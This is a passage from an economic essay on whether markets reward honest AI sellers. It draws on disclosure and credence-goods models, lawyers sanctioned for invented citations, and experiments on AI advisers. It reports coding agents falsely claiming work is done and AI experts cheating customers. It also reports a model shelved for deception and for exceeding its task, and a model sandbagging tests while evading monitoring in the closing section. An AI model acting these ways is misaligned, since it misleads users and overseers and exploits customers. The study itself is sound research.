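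Cases involving specialised legal tools are harder to classify, because those lawyers had heard both the courts' warnings and the sellers' assurances. Only 117 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers name a tool, and Vaquill AI counts roughly 30 to 40 that name a product sold to lawyers. In April 2026 two lawyers had to pay $2,500 each over invented cases that the Charlotin database links to LexisNexis tools. LexisNexis might reply that its promise covered only linked citations, and the database entries don't show whether these were linked. The tool's name may also come from the lawyer, who has an interest in blaming a respectable product.

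Farris's lawyer had used the assistant that its maker once advertised as not making up facts. The court still held the lawyer responsible and wrote that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". It is unknown whether he had seen that advertisement or would have checked the citations without it. Holding lawyers responsible gives them a strong reason to check citations, and it protects clients and courts. It also means a seller's exaggeration can contribute to a loss that falls on the lawyer and client but not on the seller.

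## Economic theory: when sellers gain by honesty

Courts and regulators seldom make sellers compensate customers for losses caused by exaggerated claims. Sellers' main incentive to be honest therefore has to come from customers, who can pay more for a system they trust or leave a company that has misled them. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly with used cars, repairs and medical treatment in mind. In some of their models, competition pushes sellers to tell the truth, while in others it doesn't, or even drives good products out of the market. The outcome depends largely on what buyers can find out and how soon.

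### Why silence can give a bad product away

Suppose four companies sell AI systems for the same job, with success rates of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%. Each company knows its own rate, and buyers would pay $1 for each percentage point. If nobody publishes a rate, buyers can't tell the systems apart and pay the average, $60. The company with the 90% system can then earn $30 more by publishing its test results. The three remaining systems are worth only $50 on average, so the 70% company publishes too. The last two are worth $40 on average, so the 50% company publishes as well. Buyers can then work out that the company that hasn't published has the 30% system.

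Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version of this result, and noted that his argument was essentially the same as Grossman's in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them. Buyers assume the worst about whatever he conceals, so he does best by revealing everything that matters to them, even if he doesn't care about honesty for its own sake.

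The result depends on several conditions:

- Sellers can't lie. Milgrom suggests that a product demonstration or a law on truth in advertising might ensure this. If the 30% company can safely claim 90%, publishing a rate proves nothing.
- Disclosure is cheap. If a credible test costs $25, the 90% company still publishes, because $65 is more than $60. But the 70% company would be left with $45 instead of the $50 it gets by staying silent, so disclosure stops there.
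- Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. If they go on paying $60 for any system without a published rate, the two weaker companies have no reason to publish.
- Buyers know that the seller has the information. Suppose there are many companies of each kind and half of them have never tested their systems. A silent company's system is then worth about $53 on average, and companies that have measured a rate of 50% or 30% can hide among the untested ones.

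The last condition is hard to meet for AI, because the seller may never have tested the system on work like the buyer's. A seller may also have too many results to show. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time for only a few pieces of data, and the salesman picks the most favourable ones. A company with 20 test results and room for five on its product page would publish the best five. A careful buyer could infer that the other 15 are no better than the worst of those five, but could not tell how much worse they are.

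In practice, disclosure is often incomplete. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that firms publish selectively, bury bad results or make their products hard to compare. When food labels were voluntary, for example, sellers of better products tended to disclose their contents, while sellers of worse ones often didn't. Mandatory labels then changed what people bought, which suggests that some shoppers had not taken a missing label as a sign of a worse product.

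### Repeat business

A seller that can get away with a lie today may still lose customers later. Klein and Leffler (1981) note in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that economists have long regarded reputations and brand names as private incentives to keep promises that no court enforces.

Suppose an overclaim earns the seller an extra *g* once. With probability *m* the customers find out, and the seller then loses a profit of *r* in every later period. If a dollar next period is worth *b* dollars today, the lost profits are worth

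*r*(*b* + *b*² + *b*³ + …) = *rb*/(1 − *b*),

so honesty pays when

*g* < *m* × *r* × *b*/(1 − *b*).

If *g* is 30, *r* is 10 and customers always detect overclaiming, *b* must be above 0.75. If they detect it only half the time, *b* must be above about 0.86. The same condition applies to a seller that plans to overclaim in every period until someone catches it, because both the gains and the risk build up period by period.

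The quantity *b* depends on interest rates, but it also falls when the customer may not need the product again or the company may not survive. A company that collects most of its profit at the first sale, as Air AI apparently did, has little *r* to lose.

For AI, *m* can be quite low, because the system has to fail and the user has to notice. If a system fails at 40% of its tasks and users notice half of the failures, *m* is 0.2 on a single task, and *b* must be above 0.94. Customers may also find out late. If the seller starts losing profits only after *T* periods, the expected loss shrinks to

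*m* × *r* × *b*^*T*/(1 − *b*).

With *b* at 0.9 and certain detection, the seller still gains by being honest if the losses begin within 11 periods. With a 50% chance of detection, the losses have to begin within four periods.

Competition affects *r* in two ways. It gives unhappy customers somewhere to go, but it also lowers prices, so a seller loses less when they leave. In the example with *b* at 0.9 and certain detection, an honest seller has to earn at least 3.33 per period to have a reason to stay honest. If every rival overclaims just as much, a seller may replace the customers it loses with customers who have left its rivals.

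### The lemons market

George Akerlof's 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'" (American slang for bad used cars) describes a market where, as in the disclosure argument, sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers don't. But in Akerlof's model, sellers of good cars can't prove that their cars are good.

Suppose each of the four AI companies can supply its system for $5 less than it is worth to buyers, so the costs are $85, $65, $45 and $25. Buyers offer the average value of $60. The companies with the two best systems would lose money at that price, so they withdraw. The remaining two systems are worth $40 on average, which is less than the $45 cost of the 50% system, so that company withdraws too. Only the worst system is left, at $30, even though buyers would have paid a fair price for any of the others. This is a *lemons market*, where buyers' inability to tell good products from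 bad drives out the good ones.

If good sellers can prove their quality, the result reverses, which is why the same four companies all revealed their success rates in Milgrom's version. The collapse also depends on good systems being expensive to provide relative to the average price. If each system cost its company only half of what it is worth, all four companies would make a profit at $60 and none would leave.

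A literal collapse seems unlikely because software often costs little to run once it exists and the market for AI won't meet these conditions in every field. An effect on development is more plausible. A company that spends money on making its system's reports more accurate can't recover the cost through a higher price if buyers can't see the difference. Erlei and colleagues point out that users often can't verify the quality of an AI system before or after they use it.

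### Credence goods

Buyers can judge a shirt before they pay for it and a wine after they drink it. With a *credence good*, such as a car repair or a medical treatment, they can't fully judge the quality even afterwards. A car's owner may know that it runs after a repair, but not whether it needed the new part.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish three ways a seller can cheat such a buyer: doing too little (undertreatment), doing more than the problem requires (overtreatment), and charging for work not done (overcharging). An AI agent that reads half the files and bills for a complete review does something like both undertreatment and overcharging.

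Their experiment gives each buyer either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability. Solving it is worth 10 points to the buyer. A big treatment costs the seller 6 points and solves either problem, while a small one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. Only the seller knows which problem the buyer has, and anyone who stays out of the market gets 1.6 points.

With no rules, a purely selfish seller always provides the small treatment and charges for the big one. The small treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 points on average to the buyer. Because prices are whole numbers, a buyer who can get 1.6 points by staying out will pay at most 3. The seller would then make a profit of 1 point, less than it would get by staying out, so theory predicts no trade.

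Either of two rules should solve the problem. Under *liability*, the seller must provide a treatment that works. The seller then provides the right treatment, at an average cost of 4 points, and can charge 8. Under *verifiability*, the buyer can see which treatment the seller provided, and the seller must charge the price for that treatment. With prices of 6 and 10, the seller earns 4 points on either treatment and has no reason to choose the wrong one.

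In theory, competition and reputation help less. Competition should lower prices and increase trade but not stop undertreatment. Reputation alone should change nothing, because all the players know the game ends after 16 rounds. A selfish seller has no reason to be honest in the last round, so the seller gains nothing by building a reputation for honesty in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

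Dulleck and colleagues tested every combination of the four factors with 936 students. These are the main results:

| Rules and market | Buyers who traded | Possible gains achieved | Big problems undertreated | Buyers' average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 1.00 |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% | 0.75 |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% | 1.21 |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 14% | 64% | 0.94 |
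| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | 1.06 |
| Verifiability and competition | 88% | 34% | 53% | 2.18 |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | impossible | 2.12 |
| Liability and competition | 99% | 92% | impossible | 4.56 |

Liability worked about as well as predicted. Verifiability by itself had almost no effect, because sellers rarely set the prices that would have removed their reason to cheat. They most often charged 6 for the small treatment and 8 for the big one, which earned them 4 points on the small treatment and 2 on the big one. An AI company has a similar incentive if it lets customers see the agent's log but earns more when the agent does less.

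Competition brought more buyers into the market without making sellers more honest. In the markets with neither liability nor verifiability, buyers did worse on average than if they had stayed out. Reputation also increased trade without reducing undertreatment, and Dulleck and colleagues suggest that it may have made buyers too trusting. Still, sellers were more honest than the theory assumes. With no rules, 27% of them provided the right treatment in every round.

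Reputation may have had so little effect partly because buyers knew only their own history with each seller, and because some cheating went unnoticed. In similar experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, where buyers always found out if they had been cheated, both reputation and competition had large effects. The repeat-business condition predicts this difference, since a lower *m* makes honesty less profitable.

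Buyers in this experiment learned from their points whether the treatment had worked. A manager who orders an AI review of a company's contracts may never find out whether it worked, so reputation could be weaker still. Liability is also harder to enforce outside the laboratory. The experiment made undertreatment impossible, but a real customer has to prove that the work failed and that the seller was responsible. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) notes that real markets for expert services enforce liability imperfectly. When liability does apply, it seems to work for AI agents too. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) found that it also sustained trade when AI agents were both the buyers and the sellers.

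### Hidden costs and inattentive buyers

When some buyers don't notice what a seller leaves out, an honest rival may gain nothing by telling them, as Gabaix and Laibson (2006) show in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. In one of their examples, the ink used over a printer's life costs ten times as much as the printer, but only 3% of owners claimed to have known the cost of printing when they bought the printer.

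They explain the mechanism with two hotels. A room costs $100 to provide. Guests at the Hilton who give no thought to extras spend $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, which for simplicity cost the hotel nothing. If all guests are like this, competition pushes the Hilton's advertised price down to $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100, has no expensive extras, and warns everyone about the Hilton's extras.

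The warning doesn't bring Transparent any customers. A guest who hears it can book the Hilton for $80 and avoid the extras, for example by bringing a mobile phone, at an inconvenience worth $10. The total is $90, still less than Transparent charges. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Teaching customers about the extras helps them avoid those charges at the cheaper hotel, and neither hotel profits from teaching them.

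The result reverses when enough guests pay attention. If a share *s* of guests overlook the extras, competition brings the Hilton's room price to 100 − 20*s* dollars, and a careful guest pays 110 − 20*s* dollars in total. This is less than $100 only if *s* is above one half. Below that, honest pricing wins. People also learn with time. Bank customers, for example, pay fewer avoidable fees the longer they have had an account. But new customers keep arriving, and companies invent new charges.

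The model fits AI services that charge for each attempt. An inattentive user pays for one failed run after another, while a careful user stops early and benefits from the low advertised price. A rival that explained the true cost of a finished job might mostly teach people to use the cheaper service better.

The Hilton example doesn't fit the time users spend checking and repairing AI output. That time costs users money, but the seller doesn't earn it and so can't use it to subsidise a lower price. A rival whose system needs less checking could win customers by saying so, if it can prove it. Hidden checking costs therefore look more like a problem of missing evidence than like the Hilton's extras.

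### False claims that buyers partly believe

*False Advertising* (Rhodes and Wilson, 2017) models a market in which false claims can be profitable even though buyers know that some claims are false and discount them accordingly. A single company sells a product of either high or low quality, and pays a penalty if it falsely claims high quality.

In one of their examples, half of all products are good. If one unit of money is $100, their formulas imply that a company with a poor product earns $25 by admitting it. If it claimed high quality and buyers fully believed the claim, it would earn $150 before any penalty. If buyers ignored the claim because every company makes it, the company would still earn about $77, since buyers would expect average quality.

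A penalty of $125 or more therefore stops all false claims. Below about $52, every company with a poor product makes one, so buyers learn nothing from the claim. At $75, half of these companies do. Buyers who hear the claim then correctly put its chance of being true at two in three and pay accordingly, but they are still misled when it is false.

Whether a fine deters false claims depends on the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the authorities catch one false claim in ten, the fine in this example has to be $1,250 to prevent all false claims. A company with a good product should welcome such a fine, because its profit is only $77 when everyone makes the claim and $150 when buyers can believe it.

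Rhodes and Wilson also conclude that some false advertising can help buyers, because when buyers trust claims less, even a company with a good product has to lower its price. In their example, buyers are 30% better off when half the poor products carry a false claim than when none do. This holds only when the seller has the power to keep prices high and the poor product does no great harm. If the product is dangerous, buyers do best when penalties eliminate false claims, so the result gives little reason to tolerate false claims about medical or legal AI.

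### Which AI tasks should reward honesty

The chance and speed of detection matter in most of these models, and both differ greatly between AI tasks. The repeat-business condition offers one way to sort the tasks. The figures below are invented and assume a period of one month, *b* = 0.9, *r* = 10 and a gain from overclaiming of 30.

| Task | How the user finds a failure | *m* | Months until losses begin | Expected loss | Does honesty pay? |
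|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short program | running it | 0.9 | 1 | 81 | yes |
| Legal memo | reading the cited cases | 0.5 | 2 | 41 | yes |
| Pricing advice for a shop | watching profits for months | 0.3 | 6 | 16 | no |
| Security review that reports no problems | suffering a break-in, if one ever comes | 0.1 | 12 | 3 | no |

The legal memo could easily fall on the other side. If lawyers check only that the cited cases exist and don't read them, *m* might be 0.25, and the expected loss drops to 20. A tool that stops inventing cases but still misdescribes real ones would keep most of its customers.

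Users also check less when they believe the system is reliable, so a convincing overclaim lowers the seller's *m* and is less likely to be detected.

The kind of claim also matters, because a user can disprove a system's report of its work with one log, but not a claimed success rate. Suppose a company claims 90% for a system that succeeds 70% of the time, and a user stops believing the claim after three or more failures in ten tasks. A user who notices every failure will reject the exaggerated claim 62% of the time, and would wrongly reject an honest 90% claim 7% of the time. If the user notices only half the failures, the chance of rejecting the exaggerated claim falls to 18%. Sellers should therefore gain sooner from honest work reports than from honest success rates, at least where users can read the logs.

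Yang and colleagues found that coding agents often misreport their work, even though programming should be the best case for honesty because users can run the code. One explanation is that programmers leave many false reports unchallenged. Another is that in the economic models, every claim is a seller's deliberate choice, whereas an agent's false "Done" is probably a side effect of its training. A developer that loses customers has a reason to fix this, but may not know how. Companies also release new AI models so often that they can say they have already solved the problem, which means past disappointments drive away fewer customers.

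Sellers have the strongest incentive to be honest when users can easily detect failures, which is when users need that incentive least. If a failure is obvious within minutes, a false report does little harm, because *d* in the cost model is close to 1 with or without it. False reports do the most harm on tasks such as the security review, where the user relies on the report because checking it would mean redoing the work.

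Outside testing can raise *m* for such tasks. One shopkeeper can't tell whether bad advice or a bad season reduced profits, but researchers can by running a trial with hundreds of shops. Few users would pay for such a test, since everyone else would benefit for free.

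## Experiments on whether buyers choose honest or confident AI

In most of the economic models, honest sellers do well only if buyers can tell them from sellers that exaggerate. Experiments can test this by letting people choose between sellers. Only a few experiments have used AI systems as sellers, and older experiments used people who sold advice.

### Human advisers in competition

In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) set up small markets for advice. A New Scientist report, reprinted in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* (2009), describes the game. Volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had chosen.

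The more confident advisers had more buyers from the start, and advisers claimed greater precision as the rounds went on. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but an adviser's confidence attracted them more than past errors put them off.

In a second experiment, each adviser had a single customer, who could only buy the advice or decline it. These advisers were also overconfident, and their overconfidence helped them sell, but their confidence did not grow from round to round. Radzevick and Moore conclude that competition makes overconfidence worse. A third experiment found the same when some advisers were better than others, which is closer to the market for AI.

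The buyers had some reason to trust confidence. Moore points out that people usually give narrower ranges on subjects they know well, so the most confident person often knows the most. That stops being true once advisers learn that buyers prefer confident advice. A modest adviser in such a market also has trouble building a good record, because few people buy the advice that would prove its quality. Buyers who leave one overconfident adviser after a mistake can switch to another.

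Buyers punish overconfidence much more when the errors are obvious. In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), 184 people, mostly students, did the same kind of weight-guessing task, each with one fictional adviser. Confident advisers stated an average certainty of 95%, and unconfident ones 30%. In the first five rounds, half of the advisers were always right and half were always wrong by at least 20 pounds, and participants learned the true weight after each round.

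Confidence helped the accurate advisers, but confident advisers who were repeatedly wrong received low credibility ratings. A seller with a good system therefore loses nothing by saying that it is good. The test was easy for participants, though, because five large errors in a row are hard to overlook.

In their second experiment, Sah and colleagues withheld the feedback or charged for it. Confident advisers then had more influence whether or not they were accurate. The more confident the adviser was, the less interested people were in buying the record that would have exposed the adviser's mistakes. An overclaim can therefore make human buyers less likely to detect it, as it did with Lijo's AI reviewers.

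Li and Steyvers found that people learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 rounds, but they too gave immediate feedback, and their participants had no other AI to switch to. These experiments suggest that buyers first choose the more confident AI, and that accuracy decides their later choices only if they discover mistakes easily and soon.

### Doubt that costs customers and doubt that doesn't

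A seller can be honest about uncertainty without sounding unsure of itself. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes experiments by Gaertig and Simmons in which people rated advisers who made sports forecasts. People gave lower ratings to advisers who lacked confidence in themselves. But they rated uncertain advice, such as a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs would win or a range for the total score, as highly as certain advice or higher. When they chose between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain.

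In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, only doubt expressed in the first person clearly led to better decisions, but that kind of doubt also makes an adviser look weak. Numerical probabilities seem safer for the seller but may help users less, because in one of the experiments on stated accuracy, confidence scores hardly affected people's trust.

People also differ in how they read confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, to separate people who answer on impulse from those who stop to think. Impulsive people took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation made the outcome look certain. An AI company selling to the general public may therefore gain from bold claims that would put off a careful professional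 buyer.

Advisers who made several forecasts also seemed more expert when their confidence varied. They could improve their standing by lowering their average confidence, as long as they varied it more. An AI system that gives some tasks a 95% chance of success and others 40% might therefore impress users more than one that gives every task 90%. But the variation is only useful if it follows the system's real chances of success. The coding models' estimates barely did. A user would have to see many results before noticing that the variation meant nothing.

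All of this evidence is about human advisers, and most of it is about first impressions. Ratings and one-off choices also don't show whether a customer would renew a subscription after a year of mixed results.

### Choosing from a pool of good and bad AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a market in which 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could use their own judgement or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Participants earned 30 coins for each correct answer and learned after every decision whether it was right.

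Depending on the group, 30%, 60% or 90% of the systems were poor. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for all the good systems and a third of the poor ones. The poor systems with high labels had scored well in testing but had learned from bad data, so their scores did not carry over to the participants' tasks. A buyer faces the same problem when a seller truthfully reports a benchmark score that poorly predicts how the system will perform on the buyer's own work.

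Suppose 60% of the systems are poor. A system picked at random has a 0.40 chance of being good. If the buyer picks one with a high label, the chance is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67.

Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, which is worth 16.5 coins per decision. A good system earns 27 coins on average and a poor one 4.5. Delegating to a random system therefore earns

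0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins,

which is 3 coins less than deciding alone. Delegating to a system with a high label earns

0.67 × 27 + 0.33 × 4.5 = 19.5 coins,

which is 3 coins more. The label is wrong about a third of the poor systems, but it still turns a losing choice into a winning one.

The next table gives the same calculation for all three pools, along with what people did. The share of delegated decisions combines the groups with and without labels, because labels made no significant difference to it. (The paper's own expected gains for the first and last pools differ from these by up to 1.5 coins, without changing whether delegating pays.)

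| Poor systems | Expected gain from delegating, no labels | Expected gain, picking a high label | Decisions delegated | Extra coins earned with labels, per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +3.8 | +7.7 | 60% | 36 |
| 60% | −3.0 | +3.0 | 48% | 24 |
| 90% | −9.8 | −6.4 | 33% | 8 (not significant) |

Labels helped people pick better systems but didn't help them decide when to use AI at all. When 30% of the systems were poor, delegating was the better choice even without a label, yet people made 40% of the decisions themselves. When 90% were poor, delegating was the worse choice even if the system had a high label, yet people still delegated a third of the decisions. Without labels, they had to judge from results how many systems were poor. They overestimated the number when it was low and underestimated it when it was high, and 30 rounds of feedback hardly improved their guesses.

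Another 30 people had full information. Nine of their ten systems were poor, but a second label for data quality let them identify the good one with certainty. They still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, which cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons. The loss was also worth only about 50 pence, and some people may have been happy to give that up because they found it more interesting to decide for themselves.

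A seller of the one good system would still have gained a lot from full disclosure. Without labels, people in that pool delegated about a third of their decisions and picked a system almost at random, so the good system got roughly 3% of all decisions. With full disclosure, people delegated 57.7% of their decisions, nearly all of them to the good system.

This doesn't show that honest sellers would win in a real market, because sellers in the experiment could not set prices or choose what to disclose, and the experimenters guaranteed that the labels were accurate. A real seller of a poor system might cut its price or claim better data. The pool also changed after each decision, so no system could gain or lose a reputation.

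### Training a model to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) let the seller adapt to customers' choices. They had two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each write two sales pitches for each electronics product, based on its Amazon description. Twenty simulated customers, each a copy of GPT-4o mini playing a different person, commented on the two pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model on the pitches that most customers chose. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

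The experiment compared each trained model with its untrained original on new products. GPT-4o checked every pitch for claims that misrepresented the product. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention its material. After training with comments, the model advertised "soft and flexible silicone material". The case may well be silicone, but the product description never mentioned it, so this is an overclaim either way.

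The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs.

| Model and training | Wins against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresent the product, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
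| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |

The first Llama model's win rate was 6.3 percentage points above an even split. The second Llama model's rate of misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14.0%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

False pitches were too rare to explain the extra sales. Even if every misleading pitch by the second Llama model had won, instead of half of them, that would account for only 1.3 of its 5.9 extra points. Most of the gain must have come from pitches in which the checker found nothing false. A seller could therefore have removed the false claims and kept most of the extra sales.

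The Qwen results also fit poorly with the idea that buyers reward deception. Misrepresentation rose by 57% in one run and 40% in the other, but the trained models sold hardly any better than the original. El and Zou acknowledge that the link is less clear for Qwen. Training may make a model embellish more regardless of what customers like. A third model trained on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the increase was due to customers' choices.

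El and Zou ran similar tests with election messages and social media posts, where false claims were often a bigger problem. Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

The models had instructions to stay truthful, so a company could get such results unintentionally, just by training on what customers respond to without checking the pitches for accuracy.

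### What simulated buyers leave out

In the sales test, the customers never received the product, so they couldn't be disappointed by it, return it or leave a bad review. The results therefore concern first impressions, which is also when overconfident human advisers did best. El and Zou checked the result for Llama with real people, who preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This supports the finding that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that people were drawn to the false ones.

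Simulated buyers can also behave differently from people. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car-rental market with AI customers and six AI sellers. The simulated renters read the fine print on 82.5% of days, while between 0.1% and 1% of real shoppers open a licence agreement, according to tracking data. Reading the fine print helped the simulated renters little, since they cancelled an unwanted extra in time on only 36% of rentals.

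The sellers in this market could respond to their customers by choosing their prices and fees, where to mention each charge, and whether to make cancelling difficult. A seller that listed its charges openly and didn't obstruct cancelling could display a verified badge. Renters valued the badge at about $6.50, with daily rates near $70, and on average 5.6 of the six sellers had it. This fits the disclosure argument, under which a market should work this way when sellers can't lie and buyers notice missing information. Sellers might have much less reason to earn a badge if real customers never open the small print, unless the badge appears next to the price.

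Sellers can also change their prices and take back part of what buyers gain. When half of the renters got an AI assistant that could cancel the extra for them, they would have saved $13.70 a day if sellers had changed nothing. But sellers raised their daily rates and cut their fees, which reduced the saving to $8.70. Sellers could not respond this way in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues because prices were fixed, so its estimate of the gains from labels could be too high.

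### AI experts that can cheat

In the credence-goods game of Dulleck and colleagues, an expert seller can profit from dishonesty more directly, by providing the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. Erlei had people play customers against either human experts or copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, with instructions to earn as much as possible. Nobody could build a reputation, because customers saw the results only after making all their choices.

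The AI experts came in three versions. One had only the instructions. The other two also had 300 examples from earlier games, played by AI agents in one version and by people in the other. The table gives the range across the three.

| Rule | Expert | Customers who bought | Possible gains achieved | Earnings of four customers | Earnings of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | person | 66% | 61% | 7.4 | 3.2 |
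| None | AI | 44% to 50% | 37% to 38% | −0.8 to 3.6 | 5.2 to 10.0 |
| Liability | person | 78% | 84% | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Liability | AI | 77% to 78% | 83% to 84% | 7.6 to 13.7 | 6.1 to 12.4 |

Without rules, the AI experts cheated every customer they could, while most of the human experts were honest. Customers were more wary of the AI experts, and fewer bought from them. But the AI's owners still earned more than the human experts, because cheating the remaining customers brought in more than the lost ones would have. Four customers who bought nothing would have earned 6.4 points between them, so on average customers did worse with the AI experts than they would have with no expert.

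Liability removed the difference in trust. About as many people bought from an AI as from a person, and the market's gains were nearly the same. But liability did not stop the AI from overcharging, so customers in two of the three versions still earned less than they did with human experts.

Erlei then tested disclosure. Human experts could hand their decisions to the AI and choose its objective: the expert's own income, the total income of expert and customer, fairness between them, or none. Most delegated, and a small majority of those chose an objective that took the customer into account. Some customers saw which objective the expert had chosen, while others saw only the prices and whether an AI was in charge. These are the results without liability or any other rule:

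| | Objective hidden | Objective disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who bought from someone | 66% | 80% |
| Customers who chose a self-interested AI | 53% | 11% |
| Customers who chose an AI that maximised total income | 20% | 58% |
| Possible gains achieved | 52% | 74% |
| Average earnings per customer | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Average earnings per expert | 1.4 | 1.5 |

When customers couldn't see the AIs' objectives, most chose the AI that would cheat them, probably because it was the cheapest. It charged 5 points for the big treatment, while the AI that maximised total income charged 8. When customers could see the objectives, most paid the higher price. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that buyers will pay more for an honest AI if they know which one it is.

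Customers knew the expert's objective because the experimenter truthfully told them what it was. Outside the experiment, a company can write "acts in your interest" on any product, whether or not it is true. The experts also didn't know that customers might see their choice, so they could not pick an objective for its appeal. A company that knew would have a reason to advertise a generous objective and run a selfish one, and customers would need a way to check.

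Sellers of a selfish AI have little reason to disclose its objective. In another version of the experiment, every AI had to maximise the expert's income. Experts earned an average of 1.9 points when customers did not know this and 1.1 when they did. Customers earned 2.1 points when they knew and 1.2 when they did not, which was less than the 1.6 they would have got by staying out.

### When AI agents do the buying

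People may increasingly leave such choices to their own AI agents, which could in principle keep better track of who had cheated them. Erlei and Meub tested this by having copies of GPT-5.1 play both customers and experts for 16 rounds. Each customer had a full record of its past choices and earnings. At first almost no customers bought anything, but competition brought prices down, and from the fourth round nearly all of them were buying.

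The self-interested experts cheated throughout, and customers kept buying from them because the prices were low. In markets without rules, four customers earned a total of 55 points over the game when they could recognise each expert from one round to the next, and 160 when they could not. They would have earned 102 by never buying. Letting experts build reputations therefore left customers worse off. With experts that had no stated objective, the effect reversed, and customers earned 184 points with reputations and 103 without.

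Experts that maximised total income attracted every customer and rarely cheated them, but they set their prices so low that they lost money. A higher price only moves points from the customer to the expert and leaves the total unchanged, so the objective gives the expert no reason to cover its costs. A company could fix this by setting the price itself and letting the AI choose the treatment. The buyers' failing is harder for sellers to fix, because an honest seller cannot charge more for honesty when an AI shopper looks mainly at the price, even if the shopper's own records show which sellers have cheated it.

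## What AI companies disclose, promise and guarantee

In the experiments, researchers decided what sellers could disclose and made sure the labels were true. Real AI companies choose which test results to publish and how to charge, and their customers may stay for years. The companies' conduct is therefore a more realistic guide to what the market rewards, although outsiders can rarely tell why a company acted as it did.

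### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised task and in "how it communicates back to the user" about its work, according to *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026). Jain also described high levels of deception, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The decision did not affect GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier in September.

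OpenAI shelved Astra 6.1 before it reached customers, so their complaints could not have forced the decision. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the concerns to researchers who tested the model inside the company. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and objects that governments should be making it. He expected some people to dismiss it as a publicity stunt but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

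OpenAI was nevertheless under outside pressure. It had recently disclosed that its agents had accessed US and Australian government websites in ways it did not intend, and it had paused some development while it examined its safeguards. The reports do not link GPT-6.1 Astra to those incidents, but the incidents gave the company an extra reason to avoid another. Internal policy seems the best explanation, with fear of a further scandal as a secondary one.

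The case doesn't show that false reports alone would stop a release, because GPT-6.1 Astra also went beyond its instructions, which can harm outsiders as well as the customer. In two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, left obstacles unmentioned more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI therefore seems willing to accept somewhat less honest reports if it is satisfied with the rest of a model's behaviour.

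### Unfavourable results in system cards

AI companies also publish findings that can't help their sales. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the model's misbehaviours. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model was less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating information in its reasoning. The model could also deliberately do badly in tests without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring.

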